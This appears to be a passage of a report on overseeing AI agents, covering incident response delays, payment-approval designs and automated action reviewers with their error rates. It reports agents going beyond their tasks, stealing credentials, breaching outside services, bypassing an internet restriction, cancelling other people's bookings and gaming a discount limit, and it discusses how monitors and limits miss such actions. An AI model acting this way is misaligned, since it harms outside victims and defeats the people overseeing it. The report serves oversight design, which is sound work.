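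On 18 June, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

In the table, a dash means that the date is unclear.

| Incident | Agents acted | Company noticed | Company told others | Company paused work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal service | 26 June to 4 July | Alert on 27 June; extent clear on 5 July | Maker of the software on 6 July | 5 July; tests resumed on 7 July |
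| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | Hugging Face on 20 July; public on 21 July | Tests from 19 July; main model on 25 July |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Australian government on 10 September | – |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | – | Public on 30 July | For several weeks, as announced on 31 August |
| Google | May | – | Confirmed in September | – |

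The 84-day Medicare delay had two parts. OpenAI did not know of the access for at least the first 44 days, and it then took another 10 to 40 days to warn the government, depending on when in August it found out. Better monitoring would shorten only the first part, while a rule about notifying victims would shorten the second. Such a rule might also help limit the damage, because Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials only once it knew about the theft.

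For Anthropic and Google, the public disclosure or confirmation came at least three months after the first known incident. The affected organisations may have learned sooner, since a company may tell a victim privately first. The typical delay could be longer, because these dates cover only incidents that came to light.

### A maintainer who said no

Human review did work in at least one case. During test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute in July, the maintainer of an open-source project rejected malicious code.

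Outsiders can propose changes to an open-source project, but a change usually doesn't become part of the software until a maintainer accepts it. Maintainers also tend to know their code well and can see the exact lines a contributor wants to add. The testers in Anthropic's experiment lacked these advantages.

The case suggests that a human reviewer can stop a capable agent if the action has to wait for review and the reviewer understands it. At OpenAI on 27 June, by contrast, the responders had to recognise the danger and then interrupt something already running. The maintainer's one rejection doesn't show how often reviewers catch bad code, and other maintainers may have accepted some without noticing.

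### Changes that could speed up intervention

OpenAI had begun changing its monitoring before it connected its agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model built for long tasks that some staff had been using. OpenAI paused access because the model took kinds of unwanted actions that earlier tests hadn't captured. It restored limited access after adding tests, giving users more visibility and control, and introducing *trajectory-level monitoring*, which assesses a whole sequence of actions.

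OpenAI explains that sequences need watching because each step can look acceptable even when the result would not be. The invoice agent that asked to send a harmless-looking file to an approved auditor posed the same problem. OpenAI adds that a persistent model can learn and exploit an approval system's blind spots. Monitoring sequences should therefore help reviewers notice more, but it doesn't help them respond to alerts any faster.

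After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set response times for alerts. It is also expanding *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which software examines a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. This could have been especially useful in July, because METR found agents that acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the software flags a concern, and the most serious alerts reach them at any hour. If the paged teams can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

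This change is much bigger than it looks from the number alone, because a test must now stop when there is uncertainty, whereas the test on 27 June continued. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers within a short time, for example because the person on call is asleep.

OpenAI's timeline allows a rough check of whether an hour (30 minutes to notify staff and 30 to decide) is fast enough. On 11 July, the agents first extracted secret data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC and had posted credentials to their message board by 05:04, so a one-hour response starting at the first extraction would have come too late to stop this. It would still have prevented most of what followed, because the agents didn't run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers until 16:07. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come more than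 two hours before the agents read OpenAI's secrets.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but OpenAI improved the system after studying this incident, and an attack is easier to catch once it has been seen. Someone already knew on 27 June, and a page only ensures that someone knows about a problem, not that they act on it.

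How well the rule works depends heavily on how often alerts are false. If the monitoring produced twenty serious alerts a day and each took half an hour to resolve, responders would spend ten hours a day on them, and researchers would lose work whenever a harmless test was stopped. Staff would have a strong incentive to call alerts false. The word "conclusively" protects against this only if someone later checks their decisions.

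OpenAI is building software that can find and stop tests across the company by type of agent or task. This software may prove as important as the 30-minute rule. It addresses the time to stop, which is the last term of the latency condition. In July, stopping tests took days for some versions of the model.

### What the pauses achieved

OpenAI also paused some of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons for stronger safeguards: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and began preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach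 ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It started the run ten days later, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

A further pause followed in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past an internet restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and by 25 September had said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models where they had access to tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

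A pause of this kind is an upstream control. It prevents new incidents while it lasts and gives engineers time to build better safeguards, but it doesn't help anyone stop an action that has already begun. Pauses are also too expensive to serve as everyday oversight. Their lasting value depends on the safeguards the company adds before restarting. The early July pause was brief, and the new restrictions OpenAI added during it held for about a day.

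### Changes that add governance

Other responses mainly concern who must justify a decision and who may examine it. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). On 28 September, it also called for *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

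A safety case could affect how quickly staff intervene if it had to report how long they took to stop a planted error. A case that only described the monitoring system and named the people on call would not show how quickly they could act.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed *embedded evaluators*, people from outside organisations who work inside an AI company, on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026).

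METR's six days at OpenAI are the closest precedent for an embedded evaluator. An evaluator already there on 27 June might have questioned the decision to let the test continue, and wouldn't have needed to reconstruct it two months later. But she would have had to see the alert at the time, and someone would have had to listen to her. Without live access and a way to stop a test, or at least to reach someone who can, an embedded evaluator can only audit decisions after they are made.

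On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

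The value of an external audit will depend on what the auditor examines. Anthropic already plans a roughly annual outside review of its safety policy, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not how well they worked. By that standard, OpenAI's response on 27 June might have looked like a success, since a monitoring tool raised an alert, staff investigated it and a decision was recorded. An auditor would learn more from a list of every serious alert in the past year, showing how long it took to stop the activity and what the agents did in the meantime.

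## Requiring approval only for consequential actions

The bank would need too many people to approve every action, so it could instead hold for approval only those that could do serious damage and let the rest run. The rule that selects them then matters a lot, because nobody reviews the other actions before they take effect.

### From a proposed action to a recorded decision

When an agent proposes a payment, software outside the agent takes the request through five steps:

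1. It classifies the action: what kind it is, how much money it involves, who receives the money and whether the bank can get it back.
2. It compares the action with the agent's *mandate*, which sets out what the bank has authorised the agent to do, such as paying approved suppliers for goods the bank ordered.
3. It runs the action, refuses it or holds it for a person.
4. If it holds the action, it shows a reviewer the evidence.
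5. It records the proposal, the rule it applied, the decision and who made it.

The first two steps are separate because an action can be permitted and still be worth reviewing. A $2 million payment to an approved supplier may be within the mandate, but the bank would surely want someone to check it.

For the fourth step, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends showing the reviewer a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and what the agent has done so far. The reasoning is the least reliable of these, since the agent wrote it. The record in the fifth step should also cover actions that nobody reviewed. In a draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, Zagarella wants a provable record of why an action required a certain level of checking and whether that checking took place. An auditor could use such a record to find payments that should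 have been held for approval.

### Which actions to hold

In Melbourne, a man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant discovered that the booking system let it cancel other people's places, so it cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and then couldn't undo this, according to SC Media's *The API was built for applications*. Almost no money was at stake, so a rule based on value alone would have let the action through. The bank needs several criteria:

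- **Reversibility:** can the bank undo the action, and for how long?
- **Value:** how much could it lose?
- **People affected:** would someone other than the person who assigned the task bear the consequences?
- **Novelty:** has the bank paid this account before?
- **Uncertainty:** do the invoice and the order agree, and how sure is the software that it has read them correctly?

Shi and DiFranzo similarly want to concentrate checks on actions that are hard to reverse, uncertain or likely to affect other people. Reversibility can't be the only criterion, because nearly every payment would then have to wait for approval.

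Uncertainty is the hardest to measure. *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Trigger Definitions*, a set of example rules for financial firms, measures it by the AI system's confidence score. A person reviews answers that score below 0.7. If the score is below 0.5, the system blocks the answer and passes the case to a person, with a target of 15 minutes. These thresholds help only if the score falls when the system is wrong. An agent that misreads an account number with full confidence wouldn't trigger either one.

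Some systems combine several criteria into one score. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, describe AgentRunner, software that controls AI agents on a commercial platform for managing chains of stores. It scores each task from 0 to 1:

risk = 0.35 × type of operation + 0.25 × number of records affected + 0.25 × crosses brands or locations + 0.15 × recent failure rate of similar tasks

Each task gets a score that determines how many automated checks it goes through. The type of operation counts as 0 for reading data, 0.3 for changing one record and 0.7 for changing a batch. Experts labelled 120 tasks to help set the weights.

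This may work well for staff schedules, but the formula doesn't include a payment's value. An ordinary payment that changed one record would score about 0.1 whether it was for $20 or $2 million. Adding value as a fifth term would only partly fix this, because low scores on the other terms could still offset a very large sum. The bank would do better to hold a payment whenever any one criterion exceeds its own limit. That would hold more payments than a combined score would, but the reviewer would know why each one was held.

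### Singapore's proposal for financial agents

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and a group of financial firms set out a version of this design in *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), the white paper of 3 July 2026. The eight firms included JPMorgan, HSBC, Visa and Mastercard, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. SAFR puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes its four components:

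- *Agent identity* ties each proposed action to a registered agent before any other check begins.
- The *controls repository* holds the rules, which come from the institution's policies, regulation, the terms of its products and the user's own instructions.
- The *disposition engine* checks the action against those rules and chooses an outcome.
- The *audit log* records every decision in a form that reveals later tampering. New entries can be added, but existing ones can't be changed.

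The components share a structured record, the "governance envelope", which contains what the agent intends to do, why, and the evidence for the decision.

The disposition engine can execute an action automatically, deny it, escalate it to a person, or "observe" it, which lets the action go ahead but flags it for monitoring. Only escalation makes an action wait for a reviewer. A flagged payment has already gone out, so if nobody reads the flags, "observe" gives the bank no more protection than automatic execution.

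SAFR therefore relies mainly on software. *Singapore*, a law firm commentary from Charltons Quantum, compares the checkpoint to the "four-eyes" rule, under which a second person must approve a transaction, but here code gives the approval. This suits agents that act too fast for people to follow, and it leaves reviewers with the escalated cases. But the summaries of the white paper by Rajah & Tann Asia and Fintech News Singapore don't mention a response time for reviewers or a rule for unanswered requests. A bank would have to settle both before it could work out how many reviewers it needs.

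Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports MAS's statement that firms have already used SAFR for payments and treasury operations, wealth management and work with clients. Fintech News Singapore lists examples from Visa, Mastercard, Ant International, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with Bank of Singapore. These accounts show that firms can apply SAFR to real tasks, but not how well it works, because neither gives the number of actions checked, the share escalated or the errors that got through.

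*MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that by October, MAS had released open-source software that implements SAFR for firms to experiment with. In November, MAS announced a sandbox for supervised trials in corporate treasury management and payments. In the treasury trials, the company will set its agent's mandate, while the bank will set the controls and decide on what terms to accept each instruction, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*. This split is sensible because a careless or compromised customer can't switch off the bank's checks. MAS also plans a "know your agent" protocol that would let a bank find out whom an agent represents and what authority it has.

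### A day of supplier payments

To illustrate the four outcomes, suppose our bank holds any payment above $50,000, any payment to a new payee, and any payment that would bring the total to one payee above $60,000 within 24 hours.

| Proposed payment | What the software finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $8,200 to a supplier the bank pays every month | Matches an order; within all limits | Runs |
| $9,900 to the same supplier the next month | Within all limits but higher than usual | Runs, with a flag |
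| $3,000 to a company the bank has never paid | New payee | Waits |
| $15,000 to a known supplier, the fifth such payment that day | Would bring the day's total to $75,000 | Waits |
| $4,000 to a company on a sanctions list | Prohibited | Denied |

The $3,000 payment waits for approval even though it is the smallest in the table. A fraudster's first payment may well be small, and once it succeeds, the account is no longer new. The reviewer could confirm the account number by phoning the company, using the phone number in the contract rather than the one on the invoice.

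Suppose a fraudster persuades the agent to send $180,000 in twelve payments of $15,000. Each payment is far below the $50,000 limit, so a check on single payments would approve them all. With the cumulative limit, the first four go out and the fifth is held for review. If the reviewer refuses it, the bank loses at most $60,000 instead of $180,000.

The reviewer can easily get this wrong if she sees only the fifth payment, which looks just like the first. The screen should show all five together and whether the bank can still recall the earlier ones.

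The bank should count the total over the previous 24 hours. If the total resets at midnight, the agent could pay $60,000 just before and another $60,000 just after. The bank also has to prevent two agents from using the same remaining allowance. If two agents check the total at the same moment and it stands at $45,000, each could pay another $15,000, bringing it to $75,000. The software can avoid this by reserving the money as soon as one agent's payment passes the check. Pan and Hou describe a related safeguard, which they have only partly built, that gives an error to the later of two agents trying to change the same record and makes it wait.

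### Who classifies the action

The agent has the most information about its task, but letting it decide whether its own payment needs approval would undermine the approval requirement. The same problem can arise less obviously when the agent only describes the action. According to Fintech News Singapore, a firm can install SAFR so that the agent produces the governance record before each action, or so that a separate gateway intercepts the agent's requests to other systems. The agent's record can give the reason for a payment, which might not be clear from the request, but the gateway has the actual amount and account number. A bank could use both and hold any payment where the record and the request differ.

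In AgentRunner, another AI model first assigns each task one of three levels of checking. The agent doing the work can't lower that level, and the software raises it if, for example, a task that was supposed to only read data turns out to modify data. In a four-week sample of 537 real tasks, 8.2% moved to a higher level while running. Pan and Hou estimate that about 3.4% of tasks start at the wrong level. At the bank's 1,000 actions an hour, that rate would mean about 34 wrong classifications, though some would only cause unnecessary checks.

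Mistakes in classifying actions are dangerous when they put a risky action in the lightest category. In Pan and Hou's results, high-risk operations ran without review in 1.2% of tasks at the lightest level, 0.3% at the middle level and none at the highest. A bank should therefore have people regularly check a random sample of the payments its software classifies as routine, because auditing only the payments held for approval would miss these mistakes.

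Written rules are more predictable than a model, and AWS recommends enforcing them at the gateway, but they also need testing. Pan and Hou reserve the highest level for changes to many records at once, yet their formula as printed would put every task that changes data at the middle level, however risky. The deployed software presumably follows a different rule, since 14.9% of their tasks ran at the highest level. A bank could catch such an error by running a few hundred old payments through its rules and checking which ones the rules would have held.

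The bank must also protect the information its rules use. If an agent can add companies to the list of approved suppliers, it can pay a new company without review by adding it first. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* warns about agents that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments, and reports an emerging rule that no one should be able to request, approve and execute the same payment. By the same logic, adding a supplier, changing its bank details or raising a limit should always require a person's approval.

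### When nobody answers

An action held for approval needs a rule for what happens if the reviewer doesn't respond. Refusal is the safer default for payments, and both Besanson's design and Singapore's general guidance on agents take that approach. But approving the action by default can make sense if waiting is dangerous and the action is easy to undo.

The security tool maker rfxn lets its agent block suspicious internet addresses immediately and gives the operator 15 minutes to veto the block. The operator must approve each destructive action, such as cleaning out a file, and the tool makes a backup first. At one level of Perforce Workshop's *Safety Policy*, the agent recommends an action and does nothing if the administrator doesn't respond. At the next level, it acts if the administrator hasn't responded within a set number of minutes, but only if the action is conservative.

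An action labeled conservative can still do harm. Blocking a suspicious address might cut off a customer, and the veto would help only if the bank noticed within the 15 minutes. Before making consent the default, the bank should check that someone is likely to see the notification and that undoing the action restores everything that matters.

Refusing also has a downside, since the supplier stays unpaid. AWS advises setting a time limit and passing the request to someone else if the first reviewer is unavailable, because agents may otherwise stall indefinitely. The bank might send an unanswered request to a deputy after half an hour and refuse it at the end of the day. It should also stop the agent from treating the refusal as a technical fault and resubmitting the payment until a tired reviewer approves it.

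The deadline should depend on the case. The example rules for financial firms require an immediate response to signs of suspicious activity, and allow 15 minutes for a required regulatory disclosure and an hour for a decision on a customer's identity. A firm can meet these targets only if it has enough reviewers on duty.

### Keeping an action on hold

A payment may have to wait overnight for approval, and the software may restart in the meantime. If the request was stored only in the computer's working memory, the restart would erase it. The supplier might then go unpaid without anyone knowing, or the agent might start the task again and create a duplicate.

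AgentRunner saves each held task in a state named "pending approval". After a restart, the software rebuilds the task entirely from the saved record, so it remains on hold until a person confirms it. Each action also carries an identifier that the software uses to detect duplicates. At the bank, this would prevent a second payment if the system crashed just after the money left and then retried the approved payment.

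Pan and Hou report that this mechanism runs in production, but their evaluation doesn't measure how reliably held tasks survive restarts, how many tasks waited for a person, or how long they waited. The average task took 22.4 seconds, which presumably excludes most of the time spent waiting for people. They also don't describe an expiry date for held tasks, so a task could wait indefinitely.

Even if the software works perfectly, an approval given on Monday may be out of date by Thursday, because the supplier may have cancelled the order or another agent may have used up the day's limit. The software should check the limits again just before it pays. It should also tie the approval to the exact amount, recipient and account, as PYMNTS reports some finance chiefs are doing, so that nobody can alter the payment after approval.

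### Approving a plan or each step

If the controller approves a plan to pay forty invoices, she gets one request instead of forty. People also seem more willing to reject plans than single commands. But the plan may not show everything the agent will do. Shi and DiFranzo cite research on delegation in which a user's broad intention doesn't count as permission for every action that follows from it.

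A plan gives much better protection if it lists the forty suppliers and each supplier's payment amount and account number. The software can then compare each payment with the list, make those that match and hold the rest.

Combining forty invoices into one approval request saves less time than it seems to. At two minutes an invoice, checking them all properly still takes 80 minutes. The reviewer saves time only if she can leave the routine invoices to the automatic checks and concentrate on, say, the three with unusual features. A good plan would put those three at the top.

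An agent can't always list its actions in advance. When it investigates a disputed invoice, for example, it doesn't know what it will need to do until it has read the correspondence. In such cases, the controller can approve a goal and limits. She might let the agent read the supplier's file and draft a reply, but require it to ask before sending the reply or issuing a refund. She should still approve each irreversible action that the plan didn't specify exactly.

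### Harm that builds up from small steps

Critics can argue that this design misses harm that builds up over many actions. *DIR Governance*, a proposal for controlling what agents may decide, gives the example of a sales agent that may offer discounts of up to 15%. The agent learns that it keeps more customers by offering 14.9% every time. It never breaks the rule, but after hundreds of decisions it has ruined the company's profits. If only discounts above 15% require approval, none of these decisions will go to a reviewer.

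The company can respond by limiting the total as well as each discount. It might hold further offers for review once the average discount over the last 100 decisions exceeds 5%. If the previous 100 decisions gave no discount and the agent then offers 14.9% each time, the average passes 5% at the 34th offer. The reviewer then judges a pattern, which is easier to recognise as a problem than any one discount.

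Totals don't help with every kind of accumulated harm. The agent that copied raw invoice rows into a report and then asked to send it to an auditor took a series of permitted steps, and the amounts would have looked normal. A rule for this case has to cover the sequence, holding any attempt to send a file outside the bank if the file contains data from restricted records. The software must therefore track where the data came from, even after the agent copies it or renames the file. *Model Risk Management for Agentic AI*, a proposal for financial firms, also treats the whole sequence of steps as the main thing to control.

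Both kinds of limit apply only to what someone has thought to track. Our fraudster could stay below $60,000 a day and still take $1.2 million in 20 working days, unless the bank also set a monthly limit. He could spread the payments across several supplier accounts, unless the bank limited the total each agent may pay. Each additional limit will stop some honest payments, especially at the end of the month, when a supplier may send several invoices at once. And some harm has no obvious total to limit, such as when a hundred slightly rude emails drive a supplier away.

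## Automated reviewers that refer cases to people

A bank can limit what its agents spend in a day, but it can't write a rule for every way an action might differ from what the user wanted. An automated reviewer, such as the one Anthropic compared with human testers, can judge each action before it runs and allow it, block it or refer it to a person. It could check all 1,000 actions the bank's agents take each hour and leave the controller only those it blocks or can't settle.

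The best-documented examples come from coding tools. Anthropic and OpenAI each offer an automated reviewer that replaces most permission prompts in their coding agents, and both have published error rates for their reviewers.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

In *auto mode*, a setting in Claude Code, a second AI model called the classifier reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic describes the design in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without review, because users can inspect and undo the edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

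The classifier checks whether an action would destroy or leak data, weaken security, or affect systems and people outside the task. By default it blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and changes to access permissions, according to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*. It also compares the action with the user's request. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The classifier should block this because the job might belong to someone else. A limit on cost or size would have allowed the deletion.

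The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive one can't sway the result. AWS, by contrast, advises showing human reviewers the agent's reasoning.

A quick check that leans towards blocking reviews each action first, and a slower check re-examines whatever it flags. In Anthropic's tests, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions. At the bank, a false alarm rate of 8.5% would produce about 85 needless requests an hour, enough to keep nearly three reviewers busy, while a rate of 0.4% would produce four requests an hour.

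### When the user gets control back

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task without immediately interrupting the user. The user gets a notification and can approve the blocked action from a list. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

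If false alarms were independent, twenty of them would occur in about 5,000 harmless actions, and three in a row would almost never happen. An early pause therefore usually has a systematic cause. The agent may keep trying to do something it shouldn't, or, as Anthropic suggests, the classifier may lack information about the company's systems.

These thresholds suit coding better than payments. If the bank's agent tried once to pay an unknown account, was refused and moved on to the next invoice, the thresholds wouldn't require anyone to ask why it tried. The bank should have someone investigate the first attempt, because it may mean a fraudster has already reached the agent.

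In an unattended session, nobody is there to approve an action. In March, Anthropic's software ended such a session when it reached either threshold. According to the current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working unless the company running it has connected its own approval tool. When the agent keeps working, the case no longer reaches a person.

### From an option to the default

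Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in March 2026. On 14 August it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, a change Hall (2026) confirmed that day in *PSA*. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, except for customers using the configuration for US health-privacy rules.

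On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Its published error rates are only for Claude Code, so they don't show how well the reviewer works in the other apps, where the tasks may be quite different.

Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers. That saves users a lot of time but removes many chances for someone to glance at the agent's work.

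Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and some customers do. An engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode and verifies each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, checks the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Vorwerck also describes a manager at Garner Health who set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

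The company gives this advice even though its own testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Those testers had no warning, however, whereas the engineer at Gusto has chosen a few sessions in which he expects trouble. The greater drawback is that leaving auto mode replaces the classifier with a person. The bank should require both for its largest payments, with the software checking first and the controller deciding on whatever the software allows.

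### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic measured the 0.4% false alarm rate on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The 17% miss rate comes from 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The classifier allowed about nine of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic knew of each one only because an employee had refused it or someone had flagged it later. The sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for software to catch.

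In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic says auto mode is a big improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a much higher miss rate, which they attribute to the different kind of work.

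In flagged sessions from real projects, serious unintended harm was less common with auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%), but this comparison has other weaknesses. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Anthropic counted harm as serious at 7 or above, a level that includes deleting rows from a production database. The gap held at every severity level, but Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with the model's grades.

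The two percentages also depend on which sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, about 6.3 manual sessions and 7.2 auto-mode sessions would be flagged and contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse. But auto-mode sessions may contain more actions, which would make a comparison by session unfair to auto mode. The result is encouraging, but it isn't enough to establish whether auto mode reduces harm, or by how much.

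### What reaches the person

Suppose agents take one million actions, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a company refers everything the classifier blocks to a person. At the rates from March, the classifier lets 170 harmful actions through and blocks the other 830. It also blocks 0.4% of the 999,000 harmless actions, or 3,996. The person receives about 4,830 cases, and about 17% of them are harmful.

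At the bank's volume of 1,000 actions an hour, the controller would get about five cases an hour, which would take her ten minutes at two minutes each. About one in six would be harmful, compared with one in 1,000 if she reviewed everything. An earlier prototype by Nuro's engineer approved about 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. Referring 10% of the bank's actions would again produce 100 requests an hour, which would need four reviewers.

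However, the controller can also let through harmful actions that the software blocked. If every block stands, 170 harmful actions take effect. If she may overrule blocks and recognises only half of the 830 harmful cases, 585 take effect. If she did no better than Anthropic's testers, the total would be about 887, and the automated reviewer would have made little difference. She would probably do better, because each case arrives with a warning and harmful ones are fairly common. But none of the experiments described earlier tested people on cases that software had already blocked.

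A perfect reviewer would approve about 83% of these cases, so the company can't tell from a high approval rate whether its own reviewer is careless. The company could make it harder for her to overrule a block, for example by requiring her to confirm the payment with the supplier.

The mix of cases depends heavily on how often the agents do something harmful.

| Harmful actions per million | Harmful actions that pass | Cases referred | Share of referred cases that are harmful |
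|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,700 | about 12,260 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 170 | about 4,830 | 17% |
| 100 | 17 | about 4,080 | 2% |

If better agents cause a tenth as much harm, the controller's workload falls by only about 15%, and 98% of her cases are false alarms. This gives her a strong reason to start approving cases by habit. To keep the share of harmful cases at 17%, the developer would also have to cut the false alarm rate to about a tenth of its previous level.

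These figures are only an illustration, because the 1,000 harmful actions are invented and the two error rates come from different samples. The 0.4% comes from ordinary work at Anthropic, and the 17% from 52 dangerous actions that somebody noticed. Combining them assumes that the bank's harmless actions resemble the first group and its harmful ones resemble the second. Anthropic has also changed the model behind the classifier since March. If the classifier had no information about the bank's suppliers and wrongly blocked 2% of harmless payments, the controller would get more than 20,000 cases, only 4% of them harmful.

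### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can run commands and edit certain files but can't reach the wider network. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. When an action would go outside it, a separate AI agent decides whether to allow it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on use within OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, the user would have received all 720 requests.

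Most of this reduction comes from the sandbox, which limits what an action can affect without anyone having to judge the action. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, therefore advises companies that get too many requests to adjust the sandbox's boundary before teaching the reviewer to approve more. A bank could similarly let agents prepare payments freely in a system with no connection to the payment network.

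| | Auto mode (Anthropic) | Auto-review (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to act outside the sandbox |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Also the agent's visible updates and the results of its actions |
| After a denial | The agent looks for a safer way | The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user |
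| When it stops the agent | Three blocks in a row or twenty in a session | Three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, within one turn |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |
| Harmful actions missed | 17% of 52 real actions | 9.7% of artificial test cases |

The bottom two rows can't be used to judge which product is better, because OpenAI wrote its harmful cases for the test, while Anthropic collected its cases from real sessions. OpenAI's 0.9% is not quite a false alarm rate, because it counts every denial of an action the user approved as a mistake. Some of those denials may have been correct, since Trębacz and colleagues themselves list tired users who approve commands without understanding them as a reason for building the reviewer.

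OpenAI lets a user approve an action that the automated reviewer has denied, but the approval covers only one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry and can still deny it. This would help with the inattentive controller, since her click alone wouldn't release a payment. OpenAI also warns that the reviewer is not a guarantee and that companies still need well-designed sandboxes and monitoring.

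### The case for letting AI check AI

The main argument for automated reviewers is the volume of AI decisions. In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026), Emre Kazim argues that nobody can supervise systems that make millions of decisions, so software must watch them continuously and refer the serious risks to people. People would set the rules, design the escalation paths and answer for the results. Kazim co-heads Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the bank's staffing problem supports his point about volume.

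Anthropic's programmers face the same problem. The number of code changes entering the company's shared repository each day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*. On the Claude Code team, AI reviews every change, and a classifier then rates its risk. Low-risk changes need no human approvals, ordinary ones need one, and the riskiest need two. According to Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), *How the Claude Code team does code review*, the team aims to spend as little human time on review as it can without causing more incidents or having to undo more changes.

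Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's figures, that the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled from June to September, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that the team can handle the volume, but weaker evidence about safety, because the team may have improved in other ways over those months and the share reverted doesn't include mistakes that haven't been found.

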